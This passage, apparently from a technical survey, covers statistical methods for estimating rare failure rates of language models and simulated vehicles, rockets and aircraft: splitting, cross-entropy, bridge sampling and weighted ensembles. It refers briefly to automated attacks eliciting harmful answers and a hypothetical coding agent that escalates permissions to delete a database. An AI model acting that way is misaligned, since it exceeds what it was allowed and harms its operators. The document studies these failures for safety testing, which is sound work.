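Grosse and colleagues warn that "unbiased" can mislead, because when estimates range over many orders of magnitude, an unbiased method commonly gives a drastic underestimate with overwhelming probability and an extremely large value on rare occasions. Arief and colleagues prove this for a normal variable with failures in both tails and a proposal that covers only the upper one, even when the missed tail holds most of the failure probability. If failures lie above 4 or below −3.6 and the proposal is centred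 on 4, the typical estimate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, a sixth of the true rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

An unbiased estimate can only rarely be far above the true failure rate, μ. No estimate is negative, so if more than a tenth of all tests gave 10μ or more, those tests alone would push the average above μ. In general, the chance of an estimate of at least aμ is at most 1/a. An estimate of one in a million therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above one in 20 million. Unbiasedness sets no such limit on underestimates, so without further knowledge of the estimator's variance, the estimate gives no upper limit on the true rate, which is what a safety decision usually needs.

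Testers often compare small rates by their logarithms, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is biased downwards. The proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which holds for every positive x. Setting x = μ̂/μ and averaging gives

E[ln μ̂] − ln μ ≤ E[μ̂]/μ − 1 = 0

The two sides are equal only if the estimate is always exactly μ. For the estimator that usually returns μ/10, the average base-10 logarithm is 0.996 too low, almost an order of magnitude. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) uses the term *stochastic lower bound* for an estimate that is too low on average and very unlikely to be much too high. Hartmann and colleagues note that estimates of −log μ are correspondingly too high on average, which makes failures look rarer than they are. When combining several tests, it is better to average the estimates before taking the logarithm,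 because averaging the logarithms leaves the bias in place.

### What conditioned tests contribute

Conditioned tests are most useful for showing which failures a proposal has to cover. Most of the severe underestimates described so far come from a neglected failure mode, which the observed weights can't reveal. Arief and colleagues can use any sampler in the first stage of their method, even one with no guarantee of accuracy, because they use its cases only to learn the failure region.

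L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe another way to use conditioned failures. The tester places a small, smooth bump of probability on each one and uses the sum of the bumps as a proposal density. This density is easy to compute, so new draws from it have exact weights.

Conditioned failures can also be used to correct the estimate from a test based on the wrong region. A complete record of a car's crashes is a sample from the input process conditioned on failure. With the rates in the rain example, a third of the recorded crashes would be in dry weather, which a rain-only test can't reveal. Dividing the rain contribution of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ by the share of crashes that happen in rain, two-thirds, gives the full rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

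This works only if the sample of failures is representative. If the record left out most dry crashes, the corrected rate would be too low. A proposal built from bumps on the recorded crashes would then give dry crashes very little probability. Its estimate would still be unbiased if the bumps were positive everywhere, but most tests would return a rate that is too low.

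## Reaching rare failures in stages

Unlike proposals built from recorded failures, staged methods can begin without any failures. They rely on a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. Most estimate one very small probability as a product of several larger ones.

### Splitting step by step

L’Ecuyer and colleagues trace *splitting* to a 1951 paper on particle transmission. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a simulated car hits a pedestrian. The score could depend on the shortest distance between the two so far, with levels at 10, 5, 2 and 0 metres. The tester then takes these steps:

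1. Simulate 1,000 drives, keep those that reach the first level, and save the state of the simulation at the moment each one reaches it.
2. Copy the saved states until there are 1,000 again, and continue each copy with new random numbers.
3. Keep the copies that reach the next level, and repeat until the last level, which is a collision.
4. Multiply the fractions kept at each level.

The product estimates

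μ = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level before failure)

Every run follows the input process, so the tester doesn't have to compute importance weights. The tester needs to know how to save a simulator state and restart from it, but doesn't need to know any probabilities inside the simulator.

Some systems draw all their randomness at the start. If a language model always picks its most probable next token, for example, only the prompt is random, so copies of a prompt would all get the same answer. The tester therefore alters each copy with a Markov chain that preserves the input distribution, rejecting any change that takes the score back below the level.

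In an idealised case, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ divides into nine levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, and the tester has 1,000 independent draws at every level. The estimated probability at each level then has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. These squared errors add up to 0.081 over the nine levels, so about 9,000 runs give an overall relative error of about 28%. Counting failures directly would need about 12 billion runs to reach the same relative error.

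The number of runs needed grows slowly as failures become rarer. Estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 73,000 runs when the rate is 10⁻⁹ and about 290,000 when it is 10⁻¹⁸.

In practice, the copies aren't independent, because they share a history. If ten copies of a state carried only as much information as one independent draw, the error in the example would be about 85% instead of 28%. Splitting comes close to its ideal accuracy only if the copies diverge before they reach the next level.

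### Fixed and adaptive levels

In *fixed-level splitting*, the tester chooses the levels beforehand, perhaps in a separate pilot run. The estimate is unbiased for any number of runs, as long as any Markov chain used to alter the copies preserves the right conditional distribution. Badly placed levels can still make the estimate useless in practice. If the chance of getting from one level to the next is one in a million, then with 1,000 runs, probably none will reach the next level, and the estimate will be zero.

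*Adaptive multilevel splitting* sets the levels from the scores it observes. In its simplest form, the algorithm repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring of N runs and replaces it with a copy of another run, altered at random but kept above the removed run's score. It stops when every run is a failure. Each removal discards about one part in N of the remaining probability, so after K removals the estimate is

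μ̂ = (1 − 1/N)^K

If every replacement is an independent draw from above the removed score, and no two runs have the same score, K follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/μ). The average of (1 − 1/N)^K is then e^(−ln(1/μ)), or exactly μ. With 1,000 runs and a rate of 10⁻⁹, the algorithm makes about 20,700 replacements and has a relative error of about 14%.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) likewise describes the idealised algorithm as unbiased. L'Ecuyer and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that some more general adaptive versions are unbiased too.

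*Subset simulation*, which comes from structural engineering, also sets its levels adaptively, usually at the score that the top 10% of runs exceed. It then restores the population with Markov chains that start from those runs. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *SCARCE* that the method's finite-sample bias shrinks as 1/N.

One source of this bias is how the algorithm sets each level. Suppose it keeps the best 100 of 1,000 runs and sets the level at the lowest score among them. The true probability of exceeding that level varies from test to test, and using 0.1 in its place overestimates the failure rate by a factor of 100/99 on average. Over eight adaptive levels the bias reaches about 8%, which is small compared with a random error of 28%. Setting the level at the highest discarded score instead removes this bias in the idealised case.

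Tied scores cause a further bias. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used answer length as a score, and many answers can have the same length, especially at the maximum the tester allows. If 150 of 1,000 runs tie for the top score, a level set at that score keeps 15% of the runs, but the formula still multiplies by 10%.

### Costs and failing cases from generalised splitting

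Botev and Kroese introduced *generalised splitting* in 2012. This algorithm, described earlier, starts each run from a single draw and makes s attempts from every state that passes a level. They stated that it gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but that the failing states it returns only approximately follow the conditional distribution. They later explained with L'Ecuyer how both statements can be true.

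The unbiased estimate extends from failure rates to costs. Let c(x) be any cost that is zero for safe cases, such as the repair bill after a crash. If a run with τ levels returns the failing states x₁, …, x_M, then

(c(x₁) + … + c(x_M)) / s^(τ−1)

is an unbiased estimate of the average cost per use. To estimate the average cost *given* a failure, the tester divides the total cost over many runs by the total number of failing states. This ratio is slightly biased but converges to the right value.

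L'Ecuyer and colleagues showed that the kind of failure in a run can depend on the number of failing states. Their example was a random point in a square, which fails if either coordinate is above 0.995. They used two levels and ten attempts per state. In one version, each attempt drew a new first coordinate but kept the second. A run whose second coordinate was already above 0.995 returned ten failures, while most other runs that reached failure returned only one or two.

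Picking one failing state from each non-empty run made failures with an extreme second coordinate about four times too rare. Pooling 1,000 runs before each pick reduced the error to about 4%. When the attempts redrew both coordinates, even picks from single runs were within about 1% of the correct proportions. A larger s makes copies more dependent, and L'Ecuyer and colleagues recommend s = 2.

### The cross-entropy method

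The *cross-entropy method* also works through rising levels, but it uses the runs that reach each level to improve a proposal for importance sampling. The tester chooses a family of proposals with adjustable parameters. In each round, they draw cases from the current proposal, take the 10% with the highest scores, and refit the parameters to those cases, weighting each by p/q. This brings the proposal as close to the target distribution, restricted to scores above the current level, as the family allows, with closeness measured by cross-entropy.

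Suppose a system fails when a standard normal input exceeds 4. The tester can use normal proposals with an adjustable mean, without first working out the most likely failure. With many draws per round, the mean moves from 0 to 1.76, then to 3.32 and finally to 4.23. About 450 new draws from the last proposal estimate the failure rate with a 10% relative error, which is as many as the best tilt from large-deviation theory needs.

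The usual conditions for an unbiased estimate apply, and the family of proposals must also contain a good one. Suppose the variable fails above 4 or below −4.2, and the score measures the fraction of the way to the nearer threshold. The top 10% of draws then come from both sides, so their average is close to zero. The proposal's mean settles at about 0.14, and the level stops rising about 41% of the way to failure. A mixture of two normals, one for each side, would solve this.

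### Linking a chain of tilted distributions

A tester has to estimate a tilted sampler's normalising constant before using the sampler to compute a failure rate. One way is to use a series of distributions, each tilted slightly more than the last. Let p_λ be the distribution with density p(x) · e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ), where φ is the score and a negative λ favours high scores.

The ratio of two constants is an average that the tester can estimate:

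Z(λ₂)/Z(λ₁) = E[e^(−(λ₂ − λ₁)φ(x))], averaged over draws from p_λ₁

Suppose a tilt moves the mean of a standard normal variable from 0 to 4. Estimating the normalising constant to within 10% in one step would take about 890 million draws. With four steps that each move the mean by 1, 1,000 independent draws per step are enough to estimate it to within about 8%. Far fewer draws are needed because neighbouring distributions overlap, so ordinary draws from one include many that are typical of the next.

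*Bridge sampling* uses draws from both neighbours. Let u₁ and u₂ be their densities without the normalising constants, and let α be any function for which the averages below exist and are not zero. Then

Z₂/Z₁ = E₁[u₂(x) α(x)] / E₂[u₁(x) α(x)]

where E₁ and E₂ are averages under the two distributions. Both averages contain the same sum over u₁u₂α, which cancels and leaves the ratio of the constants. The choice of α affects only the accuracy. The Bennett acceptance ratio uses the α with the smallest variance for independent draws, which depends on Z₂/Z₁ itself, so the calculation starts from a guess and repeats until the ratio stops changing.

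The *multistate Bennett acceptance ratio* (MBAR) extends this to the whole chain. It pools all the draws and treats them as one sample from a mixture of all the tilted distributions. If n_k draws come from the distribution with tilt λ_k, each pooled case has the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σ n_k e^(−λ_k φ(x)) / Z(λ_k), summed over all k in the denominator

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failing cases. These are the weights of a mixture proposal, except that the constants in them are estimates. They come from the same draws, so the failure rate is not exactly unbiased.

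### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a language model's answers. Its main example uses a readability index as the score, with higher values for more complicated text. To sample the tilted distributions, the paper uses *transition path sampling*, a Markov chain method from computational chemistry that keeps the beginning of a text and replaces the rest.

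In one example, the prompt is "The sky is". The current text describes a blue and cloudy sky, followed by a question about what day it is, and has a score of −3.86. A new ending that describes the sky as "blue, radiant and dazzling" raises the score to 2.26, so the chain accepts it. The next proposed change would lower the score by 1.35, to 0.91, and the chain accepts it with probability 0.87. This matches a tilt of λ = −0.1, because e^(−0.1 × 1.35) is 0.87. If the model writes each new ending, its token probabilities largely cancel in the acceptance rule, and the decision depends mainly on the change in score.

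The summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reports that eight million generated texts were enough to study properties with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Dorman and colleagues claim a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. Yang and colleagues point out that the reference values came from counting, which can't measure the frequency of such rare events, so the estimates for those events remain unverified.

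Yang and colleagues also compared the method with one of their own on events with independently verified probabilities. It gave estimates for moderately frequent events but produced no hits on events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the local changes, which make it hard for the chain to find isolated groups of failing texts. The kind of event may also matter, since a readability index can rise a little with each change of wording, while many failures can't be reached gradually.

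In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the original model throughout and change only how many answers they continue from each kind of beginning. They start N answers, each with weight 1/N, and pause regularly to sort the partial answers into bins. For each occupied bin, they draw about the same number of answers, with replacement, from those already in it and divide the bin's total weight equally among them. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

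For example, suppose 990 of 1,000 partial answers look ordinary and 10 look promising. After resampling, each bin has 500 answers. Each ordinary answer has a weight of 0.99/500, or about 0.002, and each promising one has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If five of the promising answers end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 0.0001. The estimate is unbiased for any number of answers and any choice of bins, because each resampling preserves the expected weight of every partial answer.

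Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic endings in children's stories written by TinyStories-33M, a very small language model. A classifier scored the text for toxicity, but the score was not very informative early in a story. The best versions of the method therefore grouped partial stories by the model's internal representations at first and switched to the toxicity score later.

The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for their main example, a story with a failure rate of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. The gain is the variance of counting divided by the variance of the method. Liu and colleagues report the gain for their own method, and the same formula gives the values for counting and the other two methods.

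| Method | Standard deviation of one estimate | Gain over counting |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, internal representations then score | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with learned twist functions | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.63 |

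The best version was only about twice as efficient as counting, and its standard deviation was still larger than the failure rate. Two other versions that used internal representations had gains of 2.02 and 1.01. The method did worse than counting when it used the score alone.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the average of the best versions was within 1% to 4% of the reference value. But the reference value was itself estimated from about 13 failures in 1,048,576 samples and has a relative error of about 28%, so such close agreement is partly luck.

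The experiments also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful requests. The Llama examples in the main results had failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough to get a reference rate by counting failures in 10,000 answers. These tests show that the method runs on larger models, but not that it works for one-in-a-million failures.

The weighted ensemble with internal representations had its clearest advantage when the definition of failure changed. Liu and colleagues ran each method for toxicity scores of at least 5, then reused the samples for scores of at least 3, where the reference rate was 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. The ensemble estimated the rate at between 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.95 × 10⁻⁴. The two rival methods' estimates were about 60% too low because those methods had concentrated on the original failures and rarely sampled the newly included ones.

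### Rare prompts and inputs

Staged methods can also search a distribution of inputs. Parulekar and Liu estimate how often random input text makes a particular token the model's most probable next token. Their score is the margin between the model's raw score for that token and its highest raw score for any other token. The event occurs when this margin reaches zero.

Text is hard to change in small steps, so the GA-AMLS algorithm changes the model's internal activations instead. It first fits a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce. It then runs adaptive multilevel splitting from this distribution, raising the margin level by level and using the gradient of the fitted density to keep the altered activations plausible.

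Parulekar and Liu tested it on transformers with one, two and four layers. The events had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, estimated by counting how often they occurred in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected only about four times in that many inputs, so the estimate has a relative error of 48%.

Importance-sampling methods that search for input text often returned zero for the rarest events, while GA-AMLS usually gave a nonzero estimate and had little overall bias. An older activation-based method was more consistent from token to token but tended to overestimate. Whether it or GA-AMLS is better depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalises underestimates. GA-AMLS was compared only with these other estimators, so the results don't establish that it improves on counting.

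GA-AMLS estimates a probability under the fitted distribution, not the real distribution of activations, so more runs can't correct an error in the fit. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to the tails of the fitted distribution. GA-AMLS may also reach some activations that don't correspond to any possible text.

Eshra and colleagues search for prompts that cause failures without access to the target model's internals. Their method, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers from normal distributions and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the token embeddings of a second, usually small, language model. Subset simulation then changes the 200 numbers to produce longer or more repetitive answers. A typical failure is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

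They tested ten open-weight models, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lowest estimate was 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, for answers of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort. The levels were 492, 1,022, 2,243 and 6,000 tokens, and the whole test used 3,700 evaluations.

Counting over that many evaluations would find about one such answer on average. Under ideal conditions, subset simulation would have a relative error of about 17%. Counting would need about 140,000 evaluations to match that, nearly 40 times as many. The gain is smaller in a real test because the Markov chains are correlated.

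Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with counting in four configurations, with five repetitions of each. In all four, the average estimate was inside the 95% interval from counting. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons cover.

The estimates also apply only to the artificial prompts. Using a different model to construct the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore don't interpret their results as failure rates in ordinary use.

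### Learning the score from examples

In SCARCE, Wang and colleagues replace a handmade score with one based on labelled examples of failures and ordinary cases. The method uses a neural network to convert each case into a list of numbers, then scores the case by its position relative to the examples. Subset simulation uses this score to set the levels.

The first test of SCARCE used a classifier of handwritten digits that sometimes misclassified slightly altered images. The average failure rate was 0.40%. SCARCE's estimates had a mean absolute error of about 0.001 percentage points, while conventional subset simulation estimated the rate at 0.96%, more than twice the true value. Failures this common are not hard to count, so the test mainly checks accuracy.

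The language-model test ran automated attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to judge the answers. Wang and colleagues assumed that a fraction η of users are attackers and that only their messages lead to failures, so the overall failure rate is η times the rate among attacks. If 10% of attacks succeed and one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the overall rate is 10⁻⁴. The researchers calculated the reference values this way rather than by observing failures in a large mixed population.

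The score in this test was a stand-in for failure, so Wang and colleagues used labelled data to correct the result. They multiplied the probability of a high score by the share of high-scoring cases that fail, then divided by the share of failures that have a high score. The correction depends on the type of attack. When they reused it for a different type, the estimate was off by about 42%. A new correction reduced the error to 2.93%.

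For the original attacks, the best score gave an average error of 2.6% for η between 0.001 and 0.1. The reference values had 95% intervals of about ±28% on average, so, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the estimates agree with the references within that uncertainty but can't be shown to be accurate to 2.6%.

They also prove that the limit on how often unbiased estimates are far too high still holds when the tester decides during the run which level to stop at. If each level's estimate is not too high on average, the running estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding the corresponding true probability by a factor of 20.

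### Failures that the score does not lead to

All these methods depend on the score to choose which cases to develop further. The ideal score would be the h-function, but in practice the score is a guess about what leads to failure, and it may be right for only some failures.

Suppose a coding agent can delete a database by two routes, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per task. In the first, it gains more and more permissions until it can issue the command. In the second, it misreads a file name and deletes the database without any warning signs. If the score counts permissions, splitting can measure the first route well, but for the second it does no better than the 1,000 ordinary runs it starts with. Nearly every estimate will therefore be about half the true rate. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because very rare, enormous overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

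The method can also miss failures when most high-scoring cases are of a kind that never fails. Suppose that 99.9% of the cases above some level are of this kind, and all the failures come from the remaining 0.1%. If 100 independent cases reach that level, there is a 90% chance that none of them is of the failing kind. A Markov chain that makes small changes may be unable to cross from one kind to the other, so copying the 100 cases doesn't help. Most repeated tests would then give the same estimate, zero.

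Yang and colleagues note that many failures of language-model agents are defined only as yes or no, such as whether the agent deleted important data. A score of 0 or 1 has no intermediate levels, so splitting with it is the same as counting failures. Learning a better score from examples is difficult because there are too few failures to learn from, which is also a problem when learning a twist function.

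A score that works for one system may also fail on another. One of the five best scores in Wang and colleagues' test with handwritten digits had an average error of 56.6% on the language-model attacks, compared with 2.6% for the score they finally chose. They could measure these errors because they had reference values. When there are no reference values, they suggest choosing the score that best keeps ordinary cases away from the failure region, but they have checked this rule on only six families of scores. The rule depends on labelled failures, so it can't detect a kind of failure that is missing from the examples.

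## Failure rates of vehicles and aircraft in simulation

For simulated vehicles and aircraft, the distance to the nearest obstacle is often a useful score because it shrinks as a collision approaches. Testers also write the noise model themselves, so they can compute exact importance weights. Many published failure rates are around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, high enough for researchers to check an estimate by counting failures in several million runs.

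### The simulator, the disturbances and the controller

At each time step t, the tester draws a disturbance x_t, such as a pedestrian's movement or sensor noise, from a distribution d(x | s_t) that can depend on the current state s_t. The controller receives its observation and chooses an action, and the simulator computes the next state. After the last step, a function f scores the run, which counts as a failure if the score reaches a threshold γ.

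Most of these methods treat the controller as a *black box*. The tester gives it inputs and watches what it does, but doesn't need to know how it works. The alternative, formal verification, proves a safety property from a mathematical description of the system, and the proof holds only under the conditions it assumes.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues give an example of this limit in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020). Other researchers had proved that a neural-network controller would drive a simulated car up a hill with a score above 90 from every starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random initial velocity, the controller scored 90 or less in about 1.6 of every 100,000 runs.

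### Any failure, the likeliest failure and all failures

One of three possible aims of safety tests for such systems is falsification, which means finding any failure at all. Its methods include optimisation, path planning and *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and receives a reward for causing a failure. At every step it also receives a reward of log d(x_t | s_t), which is lower for less probable disturbances. These logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one. In 2018, Koren and co-workers applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk, where the program controlled the pedestrian's motion and the noise in the car's sensors.

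The third aim is to sample the whole distribution of failures, which is necessary for estimating a failure rate. Moss and colleagues point out that this also achieves the other two aims, since the sample contains failures and the tester can pick out the most likely one.

The most likely failure can reveal little about the failure rate. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes a test system in which a controller tries to keep a pendulum upright for 20 steps while random torques push it. A run fails if the pendulum tips too far to either side. In one version there are five possible torques. The most common is zero, with a probability of 0.37 per step, so no sequence of torques has a probability above 0.37^20, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. The failure rate is 2.53 × 10⁻⁵, so more than 10,000 different sequences must end in failure, and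 the most likely of these accounts for less than 0.01% of the rate.

### Choosing each disturbance from the current state

Corso and co-workers learn a *state-dependent proposal* q(x | s), which gives the distribution of the next disturbance x in each state s. A proposal for a whole run would have to cover every disturbance at every step, which can mean more than a thousand random numbers. The weight of a run is again the product of the ratios d/q over its steps.

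The simulator and the controller may add their own randomness. The probabilities of those random events are the same under the target distribution and the proposal, so they cancel in the importance weights, and the tester doesn't need to know them. The proposal also can't control this randomness, and its estimates tend to vary more when the disturbances have less influence on what happens next.

If the disturbances fully determine the next state, the ideal state-dependent proposal is

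q*(x | s) = d(x | s) · Q(s, x)/h(s)

where h(s) is the h-function and Q(s, x) is the chance of failure after disturbance x in state s. This is Doob's h-transform applied to the disturbances.

Uesato and co-workers made early use of a learned failure predictor in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They trained it on the failures of earlier versions of an agent, which failed more often, and used it to choose the test conditions for the final version. Corso and colleagues note that this method set a few parameters once per run rather than choosing a new disturbance at every step.

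To train a state-dependent proposal, Corso and co-workers minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of failing runs to the proposal. Only one part of this quantity depends on the proposal, so the loss reduces to

L = −Σ log q(x_t | s_t), summed over the steps and averaged over failing runs

Training therefore makes the disturbances from failing runs more probable in the states where they occurred. The loss is large if the proposal gives a failing run almost no probability, which encourages good coverage, but only of failures that appear in the training runs.

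The comparison is between a policy-gradient algorithm and a value-based one. The policy-gradient algorithm extends the cross-entropy method to a neural network that takes the state as input. It draws complete runs from the current proposal, weights them, and trains on the highest-scoring fraction, repeating until enough of those runs are real failures. The value-based algorithm learns Q. It uses the averaging property of the h-function, adjusting the predicted chance of failure at each step to match the average prediction at the next step.

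With continuous torques, each proposal is a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the state. A normal distribution has only one peak, so Corso and co-workers also train groups of two or four proposals. They assign each run to the proposal that gives it the highest probability and train each proposal only on the runs assigned to it. To estimate the failure rate, they weight each run by the target density divided by the average density of all the proposals.

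The true failure rate with continuous torques is about 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the average absolute error as a percentage of that rate, over ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The cross-entropy method here uses the same distribution of torques in every state.

| Method | One proposal | Two proposals | Four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 103% | – | – |
| Cross-entropy method | 52% | 25% | 34% |
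| Policy-gradient algorithm | 51% | 10% | 14% |
| Value-based algorithm | 56% | 30% | 34% |

A single policy-gradient proposal usually learned to topple the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates were 51% too low on average, with a standard deviation of only two percentage points across trials. When two proposals were used, each specialised in one direction, and most of the bias disappeared.

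Hesterberg's defensive mixture did not improve the results. The unaltered torques almost never caused a failure, so the runs that used them contributed nothing to the estimate.

The reference rate came from counting failures in five million runs. About 98 failures are expected in that many runs, which gives the reference a relative error of 10%. This comparison therefore can't measure average errors much below 10%. Corso and co-workers tested only the pendulum, and in early experiments both algorithms failed when there were many disturbances per step.

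### Training on a stored set of failures

When the proposal is still poor, a few runs with very large weights can dominate the training loss. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, reduce this problem by keeping a set of stored runs that all count equally in training. Their algorithm, SPAIS, repeats three steps:

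1. Draw new runs from the current proposal and record their scores and importance weights.
2. Compare each new run with a stored one. Replace the stored run with probability min(1, w̃′/w̃), where w̃′ belongs to the new run and w̃ to the stored one.
3. Update the proposal with the same loss as before, calculated on the stored runs.

Step 2 is a Markov chain Monte Carlo update. If w̃ were the importance weight times the failure indicator, safe runs would have a value of zero and the chain would have no way to tell a near miss from a harmless run. Delecki and co-workers therefore replace the indicator with a smooth curve:

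1/(1 + e^((γ − f)/β)), with β = 0.01

A run that clearly fails gets a value near 1, a run that stops 0.02 short of the threshold gets 0.12, and one that stops 0.05 short gets 0.007. This smooth curve is used only in training. The final estimate uses the true failure indicator and the exact weight of every run under the proposal that generated it.

The tests of SPAIS covered four systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs for each. The first is the continuous pendulum, and the second is a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. In the crosswalk test, the disturbances affect the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The third is a collision-avoidance system that issues climb or descend instructions to a pilot when another aircraft comes near. The other aircraft's vertical speed is random, and the system always measures that aircraft's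 position without error. The fourth is a system designed to keep an F-16 from flying into the ground. Each run starts at 578 feet with the nose 27 degrees down, and the disturbances distort the measured orientation and rotation.

The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the reference rate.

| | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft collision | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances per run | 20 | 500 | 40 | 1,200 |
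| Reference failure rate | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Counting | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Policy-gradient algorithm | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| SPAIS | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

Judging by how much the SPAIS estimates varied between trials, counting would need about 12 times as many runs to match SPAIS on aircraft collisions, 20 to 30 times as many on the crosswalk and the F-16, and 280 times as many on the pendulum. These factors are rough because an error measured from ten trials is imprecise. For example, counting should have an average error of about 45% on both the crosswalk and the F-16, but its measured error was 28% on the crosswalk and 74% on the F-16.

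Delecki and co-workers obtained the reference rates by counting failures in ten million runs, so these rates have relative errors of 4% to 7%. On average, the SPAIS estimates differed from the reference rates by 2% to 6%. The comparison therefore rules out a large bias in the estimates for these four systems, but not a bias of a few percent.

The policy-gradient algorithm underestimated both aircraft failure rates by 91% on average. The number of disturbances can't fully explain these errors, since the collision problem has only one per step.

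The learned proposals also show how the systems fail. In the F-16 runs, SPAIS increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft would pull up, which delays the manoeuvre. In the crosswalk runs, it makes the pedestrian slow down and stay in front of the car longer. SPAIS pushes the pendulum further in whichever direction it is leaning, so a single proposal covers both ways of falling, whereas the cross-entropy method pushes it in only one direction. In the runs with a second aircraft, the cross-entropy method mostly sends that aircraft below the tested one, while SPAIS samples approaches from above and below equally.

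The F-16 rate of 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ is the chance of hitting the ground from one particular dive with one model of sensor error. A rate per flight hour would also require the probability of each kind of dive.

### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues do not choose disturbances one step at a time. They treat all the random inputs to a run as one long list of numbers and move whole lists towards failure through a chain of distributions, with densities proportional to

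p(x) · e^(−β · m(x))

Here m(x) is the margin by which a run avoids failure, which is 0 for every failing run. Raising β makes safe runs with large margins less common but keeps the relative proportions among failing runs the same. As β grows, the distribution approaches the input process conditioned on failure. Bridge sampling then combines the stages to estimate the failure rate.

The method extends basic splitting by using the slope of the margin to move runs towards failure, so the simulator has to supply derivatives or the tester has to fit an approximate model that does. It also trains a neural network to map each distribution in the chain to an approximately standard normal distribution. Neighbouring distributions then overlap more, which makes the estimated ratios more accurate. Training the network takes no extra simulation.

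One test used the hill-climbing car with the verified controller. Another compared two designs for a rocket that lands vertically in gusty wind, with the wind described by 100 random numbers. Landing more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad counted as a failure. A third test compared two neural-network drivers in a racing game with randomly generated tracks, and a total reward of 150 or less counted as a failure.

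For each system, every method had the same budget of between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator calls. The table gives the root mean squared error over ten trials as a percentage of the reference rate. For the two racing drivers, this error includes only the spread of the estimates, because their reference rates were too uncertain to measure bias.

| System | Reference rate | Counting | Adaptive splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
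|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The hill-climbing car has a very irregular failure region, and adaptive splitting did worse on it than simply counting failures. For the car and the rockets, Sinha and co-workers counted failures in 50 million runs, so those reference rates are accurate to within about 4%. A run of the racing game can take up to a minute, so they used only two million runs per driver. At the estimated rates, that many runs would produce about 50 failures for one driver and 19 for the other, giving relative errors of 14% and 23%.

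An average score can't replace a failure rate. The two racing drivers earned almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but one failed about two and a half times as often as the other. For the rockets, the highest acceptable failure rate was 10⁻⁵. With the same budget, counting failures established only that Rocket 2 exceeded this limit, while neural bridge sampling showed that both rockets did. An engineer could then decide whether to enlarge the landing pad or improve the rocket.

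### Upper bounds when the failure region is uncertain

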